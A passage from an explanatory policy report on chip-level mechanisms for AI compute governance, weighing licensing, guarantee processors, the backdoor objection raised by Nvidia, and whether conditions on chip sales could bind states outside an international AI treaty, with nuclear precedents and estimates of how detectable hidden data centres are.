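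The design adds a small "guarantee processor" that examines what the AI chip is doing, for instance by reading its memory or network traffic, and checks it against rules that authorised parties can update. In the most secure arrangement, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can block work that breaks the rules. It can also sign a certificate that the work complied, without revealing the model or the data.

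A secure enclosure protects both processors from tampering. The simpler kind shows damage if someone opens it, which is enough where inspectors can visit. But a government that openly seized a data centre would not care about leaving evidence. For that case, Petrie and Aarne want an enclosure that permanently disables the chip before an intruder can extract its keys or bypass the rules.

IBM and Private Machines already sell small security processors with the highest US government rating for physical protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, although researchers broke an older IBM one. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off far more heat. Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but that an attacker who defeats it has defeated the whole system. A chipmaker could reduce that risk by using both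 designs.

### What exists and what could be added later

CNAS found in 2024 that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. Nvidia's H100, for example, can block firmware that Nvidia has not signed, prevent a return to an older version, and prove which firmware it is running. It also has a protected area that keeps data private during processing. The main feature missing from these companies' chips was protection against physical attack.

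Ansari's ratings from April 2026 are less encouraging. Ansari rates a mechanism "near-term" if it needs engineering but no fundamental research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if nobody has shown a clear way to build it.

| Design | Ansari's rating | Could it go on chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Near-term using existing security features; requires R&D to withstand a state | Yes, through firmware, if the chip has the right features |
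| Fixed set | Speculative | Not shown |
| Off-switches throughout the chip | Requires R&D | No |
| Guarantee processor | Requires R&D | Possibly, as an added or replacement part |

Ansari based these ratings on published work and took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. Petrie was more optimistic about firmware licensing, estimating three months for a proof of concept, six for a sturdier version and a year for deployment. But he relied on public documents, which don't show how much secure memory an H100 has left.

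New hardware would take much longer. According to Ansari, CNAS's researchers allowed 18 months to four years for development and expected it to take four more years before enough chips had the mechanism. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in leading AI development. If a manufacturer began in December 2026, that would happen between mid-2030 and late 2034. The two estimates roughly agree, but they aren't fully independent because Onni Aarne worked on both.

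Adding a limit to a chip already sold requires its owner to cooperate by installing a firmware update. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Owners could then prove with a signed message that their chips would no longer accept the old firmware. This could protect chips that honest owners still have, but someone who has already smuggled a chip has no reason to install an update that would disable it.

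Installing a guarantee processor would require a visit to the machine. Technicians could plug it into a spare slot or replace the network card with one that contains it. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker could more easily separate a processor added this way from the AI chip, so it would need an enclosure too.

### The backdoor objection

Critics object that a mechanism for restricting chips from outside is itself a security risk. Nvidia made this case in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips (MLex, *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors*, 2025). "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," the company wrote in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It called such features a gift to hackers and compared them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's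 parking brake.

Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, as a historical example. The chip encrypted communications, but the government could obtain keys to read them. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and Nvidia argues that users lost confidence simply because the government had access.

The comparison is only partly apt, because the Clipper chip gave the government access to private data, whereas a licence only determines whether a chip may work. A hacker who stole the licensing key could issue free licences, which would defeat the export control but wouldn't stop anyone's chips. To stop them, an attacker would have to prevent the authority from issuing licences until the existing ones ran out. To guard against this, Petrie proposes keeping backup keys in several places and making licences last long enough for someone to deliver new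 ones by hand.

The parking brake is a better comparison because the dealer rightfully holds the remote control. A government could withhold licences in a trade dispute unrelated to smuggling. CNAS says that it does not advocate "an at-will remote shutdown capability" and that offline licensing does not imply one. But a government that can refuse to renew a 30-day licence can shut down the chip within 30 days. A longer licence would give the buyer more protection against that government but would also allow a smuggler more computation.

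Supporters have three replies, none of which covers every proposal. One is to keep the mechanism's function narrow. A licence check or a fixed set does not need to read the user's data, so it need not become a tool for spying. A guarantee processor can't be kept this narrow, because it has to examine the chip's work to enforce detailed rules.

The main reply to suspicions about guarantee processors is open design. Petrie and Aarne would publish the plans so that outsiders could look for backdoors and check the plans against scans of randomly chosen chips. A machine could also contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's decision. Auditors could inspect off-switches in a similar way. A firmware licence on an H100 is the quickest limit to deploy, but auditors and suspicious buyers would find it much harder to verify than either, because the rest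 of the chip's design is secret.

The third reply is to require several approvers, which would work for any design that uses signed licences or updates. A chip might need signatures from six of nine regulators, so that neither a thief with one key nor a single government could control it. But any four regulators could still stop the chip by refusing to sign. Requiring all nine signatures would make false licences harder to obtain, but would let any one regulator shut down every chip. The same trade-off would arise if the members of a treaty held the keys. A fixed set avoids this problem because nobody has to approve anything after sale.

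## Whether chip mechanisms can reach states outside a treaty

Some states would probably remain outside a treaty on AI computing power. Under Articles 34 and 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates an obligation for a non-member state only if that state accepts it expressly and in writing. If fifty governments agreed to cap the size of AI training runs, a fifty-first could lawfully ignore the cap.

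Chip mechanisms might let the members affect that state anyway. The argument has three steps:

1. Treaty members make all the powerful AI chips, or control something that every chipmaker needs.
2. They sell chips to a non-member only on set conditions, and only if the chips contain a mechanism that can check or enforce those conditions.
3. The mechanism keeps working after the sale, so the buyer can't accept the conditions, take delivery and then ignore them.

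The condition applies to the chip itself, so the non-member's government takes on no duty under the treaty, and its courts and police don't have to do anything.

Treaty members can sell chips on conditions (conditional supply) without any chip mechanism, but then their only threat is to refuse future sales. Suppose a non-member buys 50,000 chips, promises to respect the training cap and breaks the promise two years later. Without a mechanism, it can still use all 50,000. If the chips need a new licence every 30 days, the members can refuse to renew once they find out, and the chips will stop working within 30 days unless the buyer can defeat the licence check.

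The treaty's members also have to stay united. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider shared export controls under which an international authority would license chip sales. They think such an arrangement would be difficult to protect against a country that later decides to break it. A single supplier that left could offer chips without conditions.

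### Three proposals

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would make access to chips depend on safeguards. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would set rules for the most advanced AI and check whether states follow them. Members would not export large quantities of leading chips to a state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that failed its assessment could change its practices and ask for another.

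Belfield would begin with a chip registry and random audits, then require mechanisms such as location checks and remote enforcement, and only later withhold chips from states outside the agency. He thinks the agreement needs only the United States and the few other countries that dominate the chip supply chain to participate actively. He expects these countries to cooperate out of self-interest, because a state that became a "compute haven", like a tax haven, would undercut the others' rules and companies.

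The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is much stricter with non-members. Under Article VI, a technical body would by default approve chip sales between members and deny sales to non-members. The treaty, which the United States and China would lead, is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations.

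Under this draft, a non-member would have few new chips for a mechanism to govern. The members would instead rely on intelligence gathering, sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on AI hardware. A presumption of denial does allow exceptions, and members could plausibly grant one for a chip that could prove how its owner was using it, although this is not in the draft.

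In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) come closest to arguing that a treaty could reach non-members through the chip. They suggest that members could release to states outside the agreement chips containing guarantee processors, which check a chip's work against agreed rules. In the milder version, the chip only produces proof of how its owner used it, and an owner who withholds the proof risks sanctions or the loss of future supplies. In the stricter version, the chip does not work if it lacks a licence, is too far from an approved landmark server, or is being used for a large training run that nobody has authorised.

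Several governments would control these chips jointly. In Aarne and Petrie's basic design, every major state in a small group must sign any change to the rules. Each version expires after a set period, such as three months, unless a majority extends it. One government therefore can't shut down everyone's chips by withholding its signature.

A non-member would have no vote in this group and might reasonably distrust it. To address this, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every machine, and the machine would lock if the two processors disagreed. A country in neither bloc could trust the machine as long as it believed that the blocs would not collude. Alternatively, a chip could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so the buyer would lose the use of its chips only if all of them refused. This protects the buyer from being cut off by one hostile state,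 but it also means that any one of the states could keep a rule-breaker's chips running.

### Whether the suppliers would keep to the agreement

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model to ask when two major blocs would both stay in an agreement. They give cooperation a value of 1, and give both losing an AI race and suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. Neither bloc gains by defecting if:

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1

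Suppose that winning is worth 1.5 and that an uncontrolled race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe. Defection is then worthwhile only if the first defector has more than about a 74% chance of winning. Quick detection gives the other bloc time to respond, which keeps the defector's chance closer to 50%. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to about 56%, so a modest head start could be enough to break the agreement.

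The model contains no non-member states, but it matters to them because the conditions on their chips depend on the suppliers' cooperation. It assumes that defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this assumption is unrealistic and may make agreements look more stable than they are.

Rules built into a chip would give some protection if a supplier country left the treaty. That country could not, on its own, rewrite the rules on chips already sold, but it could start making new chips without them. Aarne and Petrie expect this shift to be gradual enough for the other members to react.

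### The nuclear precedent

Belfield and Scher et al. both draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Its members may export nuclear material and processing equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, coordinates further restrictions. These export conditions have affected states that never joined the treaty.

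Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s in return for a promise of peaceful use, without international inspections, and India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. The American-supplied power reactors at Tarapur came with inspections, and India kept them out of its weapons programme. This suggests that conditions work better when someone can check them. But India also built its own reactors, which no supplier's conditions covered. Pakistan and Israel also acquired nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while North Korea joined it, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006.

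Chip suppliers are in some ways in a stronger position than nuclear suppliers. According to Belfield, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chips also go out of date within a few years, so buyers have to keep buying new ones. However, servers are much easier to smuggle than reactors because they fit in a van.

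### Four kinds of non-member

The argument works best for a state that wants chips enough to accept the conditions. Belfield mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large importers that lacked effective rules for advanced AI in 2024. Such a state could buy chips that need licences without joining the treaty, and the chips would still need those licences if a later government rejected the conditions. The main danger is that the state would physically hold the chips and could try to break the mechanism in its own laboratories. Aarne and Petrie expect random inspections for tampering to be necessary at first. A non-member has no treaty duty to admit inspectors, so sellers would have to require inspections in the sales contract.

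Chips may pass through a country that has not joined the treaty. Suppose Malaysia stayed outside it and a reseller there sent licensed servers on to a prohibited buyer. Ordinary export controls would depend heavily on Malaysian customs officers and police. With a chip mechanism, the chips would fail their location check after the move, and a regulator in a member state could stop renewing their licences without Malaysia's help. Mechanisms probably add most to an ordinary treaty in cases like this, because they can make up for weak policing in a country that has no wish to defeat them.

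Treaty members can refuse to sell chips to a buyer that rejects the conditions, so the mechanism matters only if the buyer gets chips through a smuggler. A company's smuggled chips might stop working within weeks, but a government with good laboratories might be able to unlock its chips. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the most malicious users are also the least likely to respond to sanctions.

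A state that makes its own chips can leave the mechanism out. Members could still withhold chipmaking equipment and components from it. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Withholding these supplies can slow the state's production but gives members no control over the chips it does produce.

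### Older chips and hidden data centres

A non-member could also use chips made before any rule required a mechanism. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses figures from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

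Chips may be hard to find even when their owner is known. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. Aarne and Petrie propose taking a census of older chips, then carrying out inspections and adding guarantee processors to some of the chips. A non-member can refuse all of this, so treaty members would have to look for its data centres from outside.

The table shows how much harder that becomes as a data centre gets smaller. It measures size in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. The last column scales up Scher and colleagues' estimate that 16 H100s, running at half their maximum speed, would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

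| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment visible from above | Time to perform 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size | About 1 day |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres become much harder to detect below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. That figure comes from a single analysis of satellite images, in which software found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones in the sample. Four sites are weak evidence, and intelligence agencies may detect more. But the estimate assumes that nobody is hiding the data centre. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000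 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

How much this matters depends on the treaty's cap. A data centre of 100 H100s, small enough to fit in a 12-metre container, could exceed the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in about four months. Some other proposals set the cap at 10²⁷ operations, which would take 10,000 H100s more than three years. But any fixed cap protects less as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 370 in three years.

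Belfield is less worried about old stocks of chips, because a state that can't buy new generations will fall behind the leading developers. Scher and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. The disagreement is partly about the treaty's purpose, since old chips could be enough to train a dangerous model even if they may not be enough to win a race against countries with new ones.

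### Renting chips from abroad

A non-member doesn't need to possess chips if its developers can rent them over the internet. When the data centre is in a member state, that state's law applies to the company running it. Scher and colleagues would let non-members rent these chips, with monitoring to prevent prohibited training, but suggest that members could ban such rentals if necessary. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the one by Scher and colleagues restricts non-members' cloud access.

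Control is harder when the data centre is in another non-member state that bought its chips on conditions, because location checks can't detect rentals. A guarantee processor could stop any training run above the cap, regardless of who ordered it, but it couldn't reliably identify the customer or determine how the results would be used. For example, Aarne and Petrie note that a search for security flaws involves the same computation on the chip whether the user wants to repair a system or attack it. Sellers would therefore also need to require the cloud company to identify its customers.

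### China as a member or a rival supplier

China is the most important state that could make its own chips. According to Scher and colleagues, its emerging domestic supply chain produces some notable AI chips. Chinese developers already run models on Huawei's Ascend chips. The United States and its allies try to limit this production by restricting China's access to advanced chipmaking equipment, including extreme-ultraviolet machines.

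Belfield judged in 2024 that a self-sufficient Chinese supply chain was "years if not decades away". That may still be true of production on Nvidia's scale, but a non-member could exceed a treaty's training cap with far fewer chips.

Whether chip mechanisms can reach states outside a treaty depends more on China's membership than on the choice of mechanism. Belfield thinks an agency made up of US allies, without China, is the more likely outcome. Its members would have no control over Huawei's chips, and if Huawei eventually had enough to export, buyers who disliked the members' conditions could buy from Huawei instead. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with China as a founding member. If China joined and kept to the agreement, almost every remaining non-member would have to buy its AI chips from a treaty member.

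### Whether controls bring states in or drive them away

Belfield expects access to chips to persuade states to join, as do Scher and colleagues. In the draft treaty, members can own and make chips under supervision without fear that other states will try to stop them. Belfield admits that restrictions also encourage smuggling, domestic chipmaking and training methods that need fewer chips. States left without access might also resent the arrangement, as some resent the NPT for allowing only certain states to have nuclear weapons.

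*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used synthetic data and better memory management to make up for limited access to chips, and that unpredictable American policy gives other countries reason to build AI infrastructure they control themselves. The paper is about US export controls, but its point about training methods would also apply to a treaty, because any shortage of chips gives developers reason to use them more efficiently. Its point about unpredictability might not apply if the treaty had stable conditions and a clear way to regain access.

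China's reaction to Nvidia's H20 is closer to a test of conditional supply, although it also happened under US export controls. The H20 was a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for sale in China. In the summer of 2025, less than three months after the Chip Security Act was introduced, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20. The complaint was about trust rather than lack of access. A government may reject chips it is allowed to buy if it thinks another government could control them.

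Aarne and Petrie propose that rival states design the mechanism together and justify each choice to one another. China might object less to a mechanism its own engineers helped design. Nobody has yet built a chip this way, and the H20 episode shows only how China responded to a suspected American mechanism.
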